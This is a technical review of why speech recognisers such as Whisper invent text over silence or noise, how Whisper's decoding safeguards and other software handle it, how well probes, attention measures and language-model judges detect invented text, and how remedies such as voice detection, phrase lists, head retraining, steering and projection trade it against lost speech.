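In the example, a wider search favoured silence, so it is surprising that one improved Whisper's average accuracy on long recordings. OpenAI adopted a beam size of 5 for these recordings because it found that greedy decoding looped more often. Across seven sets, the wider beam lowered the average word error rate from 11.0% to 10.6%, although it raised the rate on two of them.

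One possible explanation is length normalisation. Many programs divide a transcript's log-probability by its number of tokens, which serves the same purpose as a length reward. Suppose stopping has a probability of 0.30 and "Thank" has 0.25, and that "you", "for", "watching" and the final stop each have 0.95 after "Thank". The empty transcript has one token, the stop, with a log-probability of −1.20. The phrase has five tokens, with a total log-probability of −1.59 and an average of −0.32. Greedy decoding stops at once, but a beam search that ranks transcripts by their averages returns "Thank you for watching".

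A wider search can also find stock phrases without any normalisation. If someone mumbles a five-token phrase and the decoder gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, the whole phrase has a probability of 0.031. A stock phrase that starts with "Thank" at 0.05 and continues with four tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of 0.041. Greedy decoding misses the stock phrase because "Thank" is not the most probable first token. A beam of five may keep "Thank" long enough for the stock phrase to overtake the correct one.

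Translation models show this pattern when they copy a sentence instead of translating it, which they learn to do from untranslated sentences in their training data. In Ott, Auli and colleagues' *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), the share of copies among English-to-French outputs rose from 2.6% at a beam size of 1 to 3.5% at 20. The first word of a copy is improbable, so a narrow search drops it. A wider search can keep it, and the rest of the copy is then easy to predict. Whisper's stock phrases may work the same way, although this is an inference from translation.

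The rise from 19.5% to 28.2% could also overstate the increase in invented text. Barański and colleagues counted only loops and known phrases, so a wider search could raise the count by replacing one-off inventions with stock phrases, without making the model invent text more often.

### Empty translations

In machine translation, a wide beam search tends to produce translations that are too short. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that in almost all the language pairs they tested, quality fell once the beam passed a certain size, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. That size ranged from 4 to about 30.

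Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the translation with the highest probability under the model out of all possible ones. Every extra token lowers a translation's total probability, so their program could abandon a partial translation as soon as it became less probable than the best complete one so far. They used it to translate 2,169 sentences from English to German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

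| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed (%) | Empty translations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6 | 0 |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7 | 0 |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0 | 51.8 |

For about half the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Ordinary beam search gave good results only because it failed to find the empty translation. Under a stronger model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of sentences.

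A translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the translation gets longer. If a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is more likely. A beam of ten drops the empty translation at the first step if ten words are more likely than stopping, but a very wide beam keeps it. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) got empty outputs for 37.3% of Russian sentences with a beam size of 1,000. A tuned reward for each word mostly solved the problem. The effect of length also fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

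Stahlberg and Byrne also tested whether the fault was confined to empty outputs. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still far too short. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for beam search. The model could evidently choose good words for a given length but was poor at comparing translations of different lengths. Length normalisation made the translations a normal length again, but exact search then scored 36.4, still below plain beam search.

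The probability of stopping can therefore be too high or too low. It should be close to 0 for a real sentence, where even 0.001 can be too high. For a silent recording it should be close to 1, so 0.30 is far too low. Searching for the most probable output still gives the correct empty transcript for the silent recording, but it also gives an empty translation for the real sentence. Sampling would produce the empty translation only once in a thousand runs, but would produce text for the silent recording in 70% of them.

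### Whisper's own safeguards

OpenAI's software for running Whisper does not rely on the search alone. It also checks the transcript of each 30-second segment, or window. Documentation hosted by Mintlify lists the default settings, which work as follows:

1. The decoder transcribes the window at a temperature of 0.
2. The program averages the log-probabilities of the tokens. The attempt fails if the average is below −1.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token.
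3. The program compresses the text with gzip, a standard compression method. Repetitive text compresses well, so the attempt fails if compression shrinks the text by a factor of more than 2.4.
4. If the no-speech token has a probability above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1.0, the program treats the window as silent and discards the text.
5. After any other failure, the program tries again at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, until an attempt passes or it runs out of temperatures.
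6. The program gives the decoder the resulting text as context for the next window. It leaves this context out if it needed a temperature above 0.5.

The rule for silence can miss Whisper's stock phrases because it removes text only when the average log-probability is low. In the length-normalisation example, "Thank you for watching" had an average of −0.32, well above the −1.0 threshold, so the program would keep the phrase even if the no-speech token had a probability of 0.99. The phrase is also too short and varied to fail the compression test. With the later tokens at 0.95, "Thank" would need a probability below about 0.8% for the average to fall under the threshold.

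OpenAI found that the no-speech probability alone did not identify silence reliably, so it combined the two conditions. The combined rule lowered the average word error rate on the seven sets of long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%.

The compression test and the retries mainly target loops. Without them, a loop can fill much of a transcript. Zolkepli tested models with greedy decoding and no retries on clips that repeat a word or phrase a known number of times. For the turbo version of Whisper, the worst 5% of clips had at least 18 times as many repeats in the transcript as in the audio. In *Experiments with Whisper ASR Model Parameters*, the GDELT Project, which monitors world news, transcribed a television broadcast with the retries switched off, and repeated text replaced more than half of the broadcast.

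Yet adding retries changed none of the error rates on OpenAI's seven sets, probably because five-beam search had already removed most of the loops there. Retrying at a higher temperature makes a loop less likely, but it also makes the decoder more likely to pick a word that the audio does not support. A speaker who actually repeats a phrase many times can also trigger a retry.

Barański and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0, so the program could not try higher temperatures. Their looping rates may therefore be higher than users would get with the default settings.

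The order of the checks also matters. To save time, OpenAI's code change *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* made the program skip retries when the no-speech probability was high. But the program also skipped retries for text that had failed only the compression test, and it did not discard that text afterward. A loop over a quiet stretch could therefore stay in the transcript without a second attempt, until OpenAI's *Bugfix* limited the shortcut to text with a low average log-probability.

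Using earlier text as context adds to the decoder's prior. It lowered the average error rate across OpenAI's seven datasets from 10.2% to 10.0%, but raised the rate on one of them from 4.6% to 6.2%. An invented phrase in one window becomes context for the next, which can keep a loop going. One user reported that Whisper started looping during a 50-minute lunch break in a Norwegian recording and kept looping after people began talking again. Switching off the setting prevents errors from spreading this way, but names and style may then vary more between windows.

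Another safeguard, the silence threshold, is off by default. It makes the program skip long silent stretches when it detects a possible hallucination, based on words that are improbable or last an implausibly short or long time. It works only when the program also estimates the timing of each word. Because it uses timing, it can catch a phrase to which the decoder assigned a high probability. With a threshold of 20 seconds, Barański and colleagues detected hallucinations in 14.7% of files.

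### The same model in other software

These safeguards are part of OpenAI's program rather than the model, and many developers run Whisper in other software, such as vLLM. Zolkepli reports that vLLM has no settings for the no-speech, log-probability and compression thresholds, or for the use of earlier text. vLLM's *Speech to Text APIs* also lists none of Whisper's thresholds among its options, though it does list beam search and repetition penalties.

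The vLLM documentation is inconsistent about retries. It says that a temperature of 0 makes the model raise the temperature automatically when certain thresholds require it, but gives no way to set those thresholds. The interface imitates OpenAI's, so the description may come from there.

Other programs include the safeguards but leave them off by default. In the code of one Whisper-based model on Hugging Face, the three thresholds and the use of earlier text have no default value, so a developer has to turn them on. Cloudflare's hosted version of Whisper uses earlier text by default, along with a no-speech threshold of 0.6, a compression threshold of 2.4 and a beam size of 5. Moving an application between these implementations can therefore change how often it invents text, even though the model's weights stay the same.

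It is unclear how much each setting contributes, or whether a model trained to stay silent would still need them. To find out, Zolkepli has designed a test of 34 decoding configurations covering beam width, retries and repetition penalties, but has not yet run it.

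## Can invented text be detected without a reference transcript?

A new recording usually has no reference transcript, because a person would have to write one. A practical detector therefore has to work from the recogniser's transcript, the audio and the model's internal values.

Invented text is hard to detect by reading the transcript for oddities, because it tends to read as smoothly as a correct transcript. For example, an invented "Thank you for watching" is more grammatical than much of what people say in meetings.

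### Marking inventions by ear

To test a detector, researchers need transcripts in which someone has marked the invented words. Barański and colleagues built HALAS for this purpose from Earnings-22, which contains 119 hours of company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. They ran seven speech recognisers on all 57,390 segments: three versions of OpenAI's Whisper, the Whisper variant CrisperWhisper, and NVIDIA's Canary-1B, Canary-1B-Flash and Parakeet-TDT.

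To find difficult clips, they computed the word error rate between every pair of transcripts of a segment, treating one as the reference for the other. They then chose from the segments where the recognisers disagreed most. Two annotators marked the invented words in each clip, with high agreement, and a third settled disagreements and corrected the reference. The annotators excluded clips that had no speech, had several people talking at once, or were mostly in another language.

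The final collection has 3,611 clips, about 6% of the segments. The share of transcripts with invented words ranged from 21.4% for CrisperWhisper to 43.8% for Whisper large-v2, with large-v3 at 23.8%. The researchers deliberately chose clips on which the models were likely to fail, so these figures are not estimates of how often the models invent text in ordinary use.

Most inventions were short, common phrases. On average, ten phrases made up 55% of a model's inventions and thirty made up 75%. The ten-phrase share ranged from 34% for Canary-1B-Flash to 83% for Parakeet. Thirteen phrases, including "you", "okay" and "thank you", appeared in the lists of all seven models. Some inventions were much longer, and short ones are not always harmless. The researchers rated severity with GPT-4o mini, which classified more than a quarter of each model's inventions as seriously distorting the meaning.

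### Scoring a detector

Suppose four of ten transcripts contain invented words, and a detector ranks all ten from most to least suspicious. The four with invented words rank 1st, 3rd, 4th and 8th.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen invention ranks above a randomly chosen faithful transcript. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the invention ranks higher in 18 of them, so AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

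The other measures need a cut-off. If the detector flags the top five transcripts, it catches three inventions and raises two false alarms. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 3/5 or 60%. Recall, the share of inventions caught, is 3/4 or 75%. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 67%

F1 also depends on how common inventions are. Flagging all ten transcripts would score 57% without any detection. If only one of the ten contained an invention, flagging all ten would score 18%.

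### What the text gives away

Barański and colleagues tested how well perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model, detects invented text. Its AUC was at most 0.62 across the seven recognisers. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of Whisper large-v3, tested other signs that require no reference. The best was characters per second of audio, with an AUC of 0.68. Checking for known invented phrases had an AUC of only 0.54, because people on earnings calls also say "thank you".

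Jasiński and colleagues then combined such signs in a classifier built from decision trees, which reached an F1 of 37.7%. When they added measures that compare the output with a reference, F1 rose to 62.8%.

Whisper's own confidence scores did worse. A classifier that used the average log-probability, the compression ratio and the no-speech probability had an F1 of 23.6%. Large-v3 invented words in about 15% of the HALAS test clips, so flagging every clip would have scored about 26%. A lower cut-off might have improved the classifier's F1, but the three scores evidently don't separate inventions from other errors well. Whisper's built-in silence test misses phrases with a high average log-probability, and Aparin and colleagues add that the no-speech probability is often too low to trigger the test.

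Language models detect invented text poorly even when they have the reference transcript. Barański and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both the reference and Whisper's transcript. GPT-4o mini caught 62.6% of the invented text, but only 30.1% of its flags were correct. Half of Gemini's flags were correct, but it caught only 35.7%. Their F1 scores were almost the same, at 40.7% for GPT-4o mini and 41.6% for Gemini.

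The task is difficult partly because these judges have no access to the audio. The annotators' definition depends on whether the extra words resemble the sound, and a judge that reads two texts can only estimate this from the spelling. Jasiński and colleagues got better results from a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which had an F1 of 49.3%. Adding a list of Whisper's known inventions to its instructions raised F1 to 56.2%, and ten worked examples raised it to 58.7%. Without the reference transcript, F1 fell to 32.8%.

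### Reading the decoder's state

The decoder computes a vector at every layer for each token it writes. A probe can test these vectors for signs of invention that are not visible in the words. Barański and colleagues took the vector from layer 21 of large-v3's 32 decoder layers, at the point where the model had just ended the transcript. They trained a logistic regression on it, which multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The training and test clips came from different earnings calls.

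This probe reached an F1 of 53.1%, and one that used layers 2, 13 and 23 together reached 56.1%. Both did better than the two original language-model judges, although the probes used no reference.

Jasiński and colleagues instead gave a small neural network the decoder's vectors for the whole transcript. The network processes the sequence in both directions, so it can use changes from one token to the next. The table compares its result with those of the other detectors on Whisper large-v3.

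| Detector | Needs a reference? | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's confidence scores | No | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, no reference | No | 32.8 |
| Text measures, no reference | No | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 40.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 41.6 |
| Probe on layer 21 | No | 53.1 |
| Probe on layers 2, 13 and 23 | No | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, phrase list and examples | Yes | 58.7 |
| Network reading the whole sequence | No | 62.1 |
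| Text measures with a reference | Yes | 62.8 |
| Text measures and network combined | Yes | 68.3 |

The decoder's state therefore contains useful information that the finished text lacks, and this information is present in more than one layer. When Jasiński and colleagues tested simple probes on each layer separately, probes on the middle layers all did about equally well, with AUCs up to 0.82, while those on the earliest and latest layers did worse.

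Longer inventions were easier to catch. The text classifier, the best language-model judge and the network all caught the same 39% of inventions, mostly phrases of several words. All three missed another 12%, almost all of them single words such as "was" or "the". An extra "the" rarely matters, although a single invented word such as "not" could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### What an F1 of 56% means for a proofreader

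The published percentages for the three-layer probe correspond to about 62 cases of invented text caught, 44 missed and 53 false alarms among about 710 clips. A proofreader who listened only to the flagged clips would check 115 recordings instead of 710, and almost half of the 115 would have no invented text in their transcripts. About one in 14 of the skipped clips would still have some, compared with one in seven of all the clips.

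The probe labelled 86.4% of clips correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would score about 85%, so accuracy overstates how well the probe works.

Inventions are rarer in ordinary recordings, so a larger share of the probe's flags would be wrong. Suppose one clip in 100 contains an invention, and the probe keeps the same recall and 9% rate of false alarms on faithful clips. In 10,000 clips, it would catch about 58 of the 100 inventions and raise about 860 false alarms, so only one flag in 16 would be right. The actual share of correct flags would probably be higher, since clearer recordings should cause fewer false alarms. Still, the probe is better suited to choosing which clips to check first than to certifying that the rest are free of inventions.

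### Invention or difficult audio?

Invented text is more common when the audio is hard to transcribe. A probe could therefore score well by recognising difficult audio, without detecting anything specific to invention.

*Beyond Transcription* reports much higher scores than HALAS, but on a task where this shortcut would work. It compared 150 clips that Whisper had transcribed perfectly with the 200 that had the highest word error rates. A probe on the decoder's final vector distinguished the two groups with 93.4% accuracy on audiobooks and 88.1% on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. For Qwen2-Audio, accuracy was 70.2% and 83.6%, respectively.

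The researchers describe this as predicting hallucinations, but nobody marked which of the bad transcripts contained invented words. Many could be mishearings. The researchers matched the two groups on transcript length but not on audio quality. Another of their probes, on Whisper's encoder, distinguished the easier audiobook recordings from the harder ones with 90% accuracy, so the model contains information about difficulty.

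HALAS is a stricter test because all its clips are difficult and many of the faithful transcripts contain other errors. But some clips are still harder than others, so its probes may also rely partly on difficulty. Comparing inventions with mishearings that have the same word error rate and similar audio would better show whether the probes detect invention or difficulty. Erasing a word's sound and checking whether the model still predicts it tests dependence on the audio more directly, but requires rerunning the model for each word.

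In a separate experiment, *Beyond Transcription* used a probe on Whisper's decoder to distinguish speech from non-speech. The probe was 100% accurate at layers 10 to 28, even though the experiment used non-speech clips for which Whisper had written coherent words. This suggests that the decoder had the information that nobody was speaking but wrote words anyway. However, the speech and non-speech clips came from different collections, so the probe could also have used differences in how they were recorded.

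A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. For looping, the researchers also replaced the output of one part of Whisper's decoder, the attention to the audio in layer 23, with values from a clean recording. This stopped the loop in 76% of 102 loop-prone recordings, which is stronger evidence that this part is involved.

### When the labels measure something else

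A probe learns to predict its labels, and automatic labels often mark something other than invented text. Aparin and colleagues trained probes on Whisper's encoder using non-speech audio, and labelled a clip as hallucinated if Whisper's built-in filter failed to discard the output. Their probes therefore predict the filter's decision, which depends on the same confidence scores that performed poorly on HALAS. For audio without speech, that decision may be a reasonable substitute for a hallucination label, since any words that get through are invented. It would not work for real speech, where a transcript that passes the filter is usually at least partly right.

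In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) checked how misleading such a label can be, using two speech recognisers, one based on CTC and the other on a transducer. Their automatic rule compares each output with a reference transcript and mainly flags outputs that share no run of four words with it. It flagged 185 outputs from the CTC model and 116 from the transducer. A language model judged only 1 of the 185 and 8 of the 116 to be both fluent and substantially off-topic.

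The rule fails because one wrong word can break every run of four words in a short sentence. One recogniser wrote "pay" for "paid" in "fellow wrestlers also paid tribute to luna". Every four-word run in the reference includes "paid", so the rule flagged the transcript even though it was easy to understand.

Even the confirmed cases are doubtful. In one, the speaker says that birds "still look like a dinosaur" and the transcript has "look like a diamond sword". The judge called this a fabrication, but "diamond sword" sounds rather like "dinosaur", so it would probably count as a mishearing under the HALAS annotators' definition.

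### Attention in speech LLMs

Another way to look inside the model is to examine its attention weights, which control how much it draws on each part of the audio and text. Each layer has several sets of these weights, one per head. In some heads of a speech LLM, the weight shifts to later parts of the recording as the model writes more of the transcript.

Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, show an example from Voxtral in which this movement breaks down during an invention, and the weight falls back to the start of the audio. They turned such patterns into four measures for each head:

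- the share of attention on the audio rather than on the text written so far
- how similar the attention to the audio is from one token to the next
- how widely the attention spreads over the audio
- how widely it spreads over the text

They averaged each measure over the transcript and trained a logistic regression on the averages, using 40,000 clips of parliamentary speeches in four languages. They compared detectors by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.03, the share of clips that contain invented text.

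On other parliamentary speeches, the attention detector scored up to 0.58 for Qwen2-Audio, compared with 0.49 for the best measure of the model's uncertainty. The gap was larger for Voxtral, where the detector scored up to 0.69 and the best uncertainty measure scored 0.44.

On noisier telephone calls, Voxtral's detector still did about as well as the uncertainty measures, but Qwen2-Audio's detector flagged far too many calls. It flagged 67% to 79% of them, depending on which measures it used, when only about 21% had the hallucination label. Its F1 was at most 0.45, compared with 0.58 for perplexity computed from the speech LLM's own probabilities.

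Waldendorf and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to a badly placed cut-off, because PR-AUC was no lower on the calls (about 0.60) than on the speeches. But random guessing would score 0.21 on the calls and 0.03 on the speeches, so the same PR-AUC reflects a weaker ranking on the calls. Moving the cut-off would therefore fix only part of the problem.

Their labels are also biased towards severe errors. They labelled a transcript as hallucinated if its word error rate plus a score for changed meaning exceeded 0.7. On 1,950 transcripts they had checked by hand, this rule was almost always right when it flagged a transcript, but it caught only 44% of the inventions. Some of the detector's apparent false alarms may therefore be real inventions. The rule may also make uncertainty measures look better on noisy calls, where models tend to be uncertain about mishearings as well.

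Simple confidence scores can be useful in other audio tasks. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) tested several uncertainty measures on multiple-choice questions about recordings. The probability of the first answer token did better on average than methods that require more computation, such as sampling several answers or asking the model to verify its own answer.

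### How well detectors carry over

The detectors' performance fell more when the task changed than when the recordings changed. Waldendorf and colleagues applied their transcription detectors to speech translation, where random guessing would score 0.05. The detectors scored 0.15 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.08 for Voxtral, and flagged more than 80% of translations. New detectors trained on translations scored 0.44 for both models. The most informative heads for the two tasks overlapped by only 8% to 32%, depending on the measure and model. The change of task may not be the only cause of the drop, because the labels also differed. For translation, the researchers marked the 5% of outputs with the lowest quality scores.

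The HALAS probes seem to transfer better. Barański and colleagues tested them on speech with added non-speech sound, and the three-layer probe's F1 rose from 56.1% on HALAS to 77.3%. Much of that rise comes from the larger share of clips with invented text, about 46% of the new set judging by the published scores. Flagging every clip would have given an F1 of 63% there, compared with 26% on HALAS. The probe caught 73% of inventions, up from 58%, but it also wrongly flagged about 14% of faithful clips, up from 9%. It therefore separated the two groups about as well as before, which is a good result on audio unlike its training data.

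Training on varied data seems to help. Aparin and colleagues' probes for large-v3 had an average AUC of 0.79 when trained and tested on a single collection of background noise, but only 0.59 on a broader collection of sounds. Training on three collections together gave 0.76 on the broader collection and 0.80 on city sounds that were not in the training data.

A hallucination detector for text models can score well by recognising the type of task instead of the hallucination. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined a benchmark that combines question answering, summarising and writing text from structured data. One model, LLaMA-2 7B, hallucinated in 86% of the structured-data answers and about half of the others. A rule that flagged every structured-data answer and nothing else had an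 AUC of 0.71, close to the leading detector's 0.73 to 0.75. The AUCs of probes trained on this benchmark fell to about 0.5, or chance level, when they were tested on another.

A detector for speech transcripts could take the same shortcut by learning that transcripts of phone calls contain more invented text than transcripts of speeches. Testing the detector within one kind of recording, as HALAS does, limits this problem.

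Training probes on narrow data may be part of the problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of true and false statement in a text model often worked on related kinds but missed sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on each. This suggests that a general signal can exist even when a probe trained on one kind of data misses it, but it does not show that the same holds for speech.

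### Using a second recogniser

Transcribing a recording twice and looking for differences is a check that needs no labelled examples of invented text. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a transcription system for lectures and interviews, compares Whisper's output with that of wav2vec2, a CTC model. It also compares Whisper's transcript of the original recording with its transcript of a stretched copy.

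The clips chosen for HALAS were those on which seven recognisers disagreed most, yet Whisper large-v3 invented nothing in about three-quarters of them. Strong disagreement therefore often indicates difficult audio rather than invented text.

Agreement between recognisers can also be misleading, because all seven invented some of the same phrases. The three standard Whisper versions had especially similar distributions of invented phrases, so one would be a poor check on another. A recogniser with a different design and training data is less likely to invent the same phrase on the same clip.

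## Can a recogniser learn to stay silent without losing real speech?

To reduce invented text, developers can cut out non-speech audio before it reaches the recogniser, delete phrases the recogniser is known to invent, or change the recogniser itself. Any of these can also remove words that someone really said.

### Cutting out silence first

Barański and colleagues compared remedies that leave Whisper's weights unchanged. They again added non-speech sound around speech recordings, this time using sounds they had not used to build their list of known inventions. The table gives the results when the added sound doesn't overlap the speech. WebRTC and Silero are widely used VADs.

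| Remedy | Files with detected inventions (%) | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 104.8 |
| WebRTC VAD | 12.5 | 68.3 |
| Silence threshold of 20 seconds | 14.6 | 39.8 |
| Deleting loops and listed phrases | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| Silero VAD | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| Silero VAD, then deletion | 0.0 | 6.5 |

The zeros are guaranteed because the researchers used the same rule to detect and delete invented text, so word error rate is the fairer comparison. Deletion changed only about a fifth of the transcripts but lowered it by 88 percentage points. If the affected clips were of typical length, their transcripts had about four extra words for every word spoken.

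The researchers kept only the stretches that the Silero VAD marked as speech and joined them into one file for Whisper. This stops Whisper from writing captions over the removed sound, but it also loses any speech that Silero discarded.

Whispering shows how large that loss can be. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested dictation systems on 16 whispered messages from one speaker. Whisper's error rate was 10.1% when it received all the audio and 51.4% when Silero dropped whatever it judged to be silence. On recordings of 107 people whispering a well-known passage, the rates were 11.5% and 42.9%, and most of the errors were missing words. When the same people read the passage aloud, Whisper did slightly better with Silero, at 1.0% against 1.5% without it.

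Part of this loss comes from the VAD's settings. When Mansoor and colleagues ran another recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, behind its own speech detector, the system missed 32.2% of the words in the whispered messages. A more permissive setting cut that to 5.7% without causing the system to write text during silence, though they tested this on only ten clips without speech. Ordinary conversation is much easier to detect. *Beyond Fresh Starts* (2026) reports that, with a shorter minimum turn length, Silero's speech regions covered about 98.8% of the words in a collection of telephone calls.

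A VAD can also let the wrong sound through. *Window Size Matters* (Kumar, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a detector called TEN VAD separates speech from other sound in noisy audiobook recordings. Its AUC was 0.917 overall but only 0.509, about chance, when the noise was other people talking at roughly three times the power of the main voice. Background talk is speech, so marking it as speech is not exactly wrong, but the recogniser then receives voices the user did not want transcribed.

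*Calm-Whisper* reports that Silero classified only 61% of the environmental sound clips in ESC-50 correctly, so nearly four in ten would have reached the recogniser. A test in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* was more favourable to VADs. WhisperX, which runs Whisper behind a VAD, wrote text on an average of 5.2% of clips across three non-speech collections, including ESC-50, and rejected none of the audiobook clips. The figures are compatible because they come from different set-ups and Whisper doesn't write text for every clip that gets past a VAD.

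### Deleting known phrases

A phrase list has to leave out invented phrases that people also say often. Barański and colleagues kept a phrase only if Whisper had invented it more than four times and a language model of Wikipedia text gave it a log-probability below −10. This rule keeps "thanks for watching", at −13.3, but excludes "thank you", at −9.2, which made up a quarter of everything Whisper wrote over non-speech audio. The rule excludes 11 of the 15 most common outputs, and those 11 make up 39% of the total.

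Phrases that stay on the list can still be real speech. If a presenter ends a video with "thanks for watching", the filter deletes the words. Barański and colleagues suggest aligning each suspect phrase with the audio and checking for sounds with a low probability or an implausible duration. They also suggest adapting the list to the setting, since a doctor is unlikely to say "subtitles by" during a consultation.

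Zolkepli merged this list with others into a collection of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On real recordings in which a VAD found no speech, 53.6% of Whisper large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase in the collection. Roughly 18% to 22% of outputs on clips with speech from the same pool also matched, and a text-only filter cannot identify which of those phrases were actually spoken. Zolkepli concludes that a phrase list works only once the audio is known to be blank, but a developer could then delete the whole transcript without using a list.

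A list can also miss invented text when the sounds differ from those used to build it. *Hallucination Space Projection* built its own list from 1,200 ESC-50 clips. The list reduced the share of clips that produced text from 44.3% to 38.8% on other ESC-50 clips, but only from 76.1% to 75.4% on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds.

### Retraining a few attention heads

*Calm-Whisper* looks for the part of the decoder that produces the invented text. Each of the 32 layers in large-v3's decoder has 20 self-attention heads, numbered 0 to 19, which draw on the text written so far. The researchers switched off all the heads that shared a number, one number at a time, and ran Whisper on UrbanSound8K, where the intact model wrote something on 99.97% of clips. Switching off the heads reduced this rate for eight of the 20 numbers, and by more than 30% for number 1.

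Switching off numbers 1, 6 and 11 together reduced the rate of invented text to 24.1%, but raised the word error rate on clear audiobook recordings from 2.12% to 3.57%. The effects were not additive. Switching off number 0 as well raised the rate of invented text to 28.9% and the word error rate to 15.9%.

The researchers then switched every head back on and trained only heads 1, 6 and 11 on 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, Whisper produced text for 15.5% of the city sounds, and its word error rate on clear audiobooks was 2.19%, almost unchanged.

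When they instead trained the whole decoder on the same data, the rate of invented text fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate rose to 100%. A recogniser that returns an empty transcript for every recording scores exactly 100%, because it deletes every word. The training data contained no speech, so the decoder could fit it perfectly by never writing anything.

The "three heads" are really 96 of the decoder's 640, because the same head number refers to an unrelated head in each layer. The researchers chose the heads and reported the final result on the same UrbanSound8K clips, which probably makes the method look better than it would on new sounds. They measured accuracy only on English audiobooks.

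### Steering the encoder

Aparin and colleagues changed the encoder's vectors while Whisper was running, without changing the model's weights. They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. For large-v3, the set has 10,240 features, and 50 are active at a time. They used logistic regression to find the features that best predicted whether Whisper's text would get past its built-in silence filter.

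To steer the model, they shifted the ten most predictive features by five times their average value, each in the direction associated with silence, then converted the result back into an ordinary encoder vector. Steering the last encoder layer reduced the rate on their full non-speech test set from 86.9% to 29.0%, while the word error rate on clear audiobooks rose from 2.11% to 2.38%. Steering two layers reduced the non-speech rate only slightly further, to 27.3%, and raised the word error rate to 3.70%.

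The damage in Chinese was far greater. Steering the last layer raised the character error rate from 9.3% to 42.9% on one Chinese test set and from 10.5% to 39.3% on another. Some of this damage came from the autoencoder, which had not been trained on Chinese speech. Passing the vectors through the autoencoder without steering doubled the error rate on the first set, averaged over the encoder's layers.

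Stronger steering can make the recogniser useless. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with Whisper small, in which a non-speech clip counted as a false detection if the no-speech probability was below 0.5. Moderate steering cut false detections from 37% to 11% and raised the word error rate from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

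### Removing directions from the decoder

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* changes the decoder's vectors instead. The researchers ran Whisper on non-speech clips, some of which produced text and some of which did not. They subtracted the decoder's vectors for one group from those for the other and found the few directions that accounted for most of the difference. For large-v3, they used four directions at layer 28.

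While Whisper runs, the method removes the part of each vector that lies along these directions:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the decoder's vector, the rows of B are the directions, and α is the strength. At α = 1, the method completely removes the part of h that lies along those directions. For example, if the only direction were the first axis, the vector (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

Applying the projection to every recording harms the transcription of real speech, so the program uses it only if a normal run of Whisper gives a no-speech probability of at least 0.05. Whisper then runs again with the projection, which tends to raise that probability on non-speech audio. If the new probability is above 0.6, the program discards the text.

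The gated method reduced the share of ESC-50 clips for which the program produced text from 44.3% to 8.4%. But it also increased the share of clear audiobook clips that the program discarded from 0.04% to 2.9%. Without the gate, the method discarded 10.5% of them. On harder audiobook recordings, the medium-sized Whisper discarded almost 10% of clips with the gated method.

The table compares the methods on large-v3. All the non-speech figures are for UrbanSound8K, and the word error rates are for clear audiobooks.

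| Method | Part changed | Clips with text, before and after (%) | WER, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three head numbers switched off | Decoder | 99.97 → 24.1 | 2.12 → 3.57 |
| Three head numbers retrained | Decoder | 99.97 → 15.5 | 2.12 → 2.19 |
| Steering, last layer | Encoder | 96.0 → 30.7 | 2.11 → 2.38 |
| Steering, two layers | Encoder | 96.0 → 19.9 | 2.11 → 3.70 |
| Projection with gate | Decoder | 76.1 → 2.7 | 4.06 → 6.17 |
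| Projection on everything | Decoder | 76.1 → 0.9 | 4.06 → 12.95 |

The rate in *Calm-Whisper* counts any text, while the rates in the steering and projection studies count only text that gets past a filter. Steering and projection may therefore work partly by making the filter discard text that the decoder still writes. In software without such a filter, some of that text could reach the reader.

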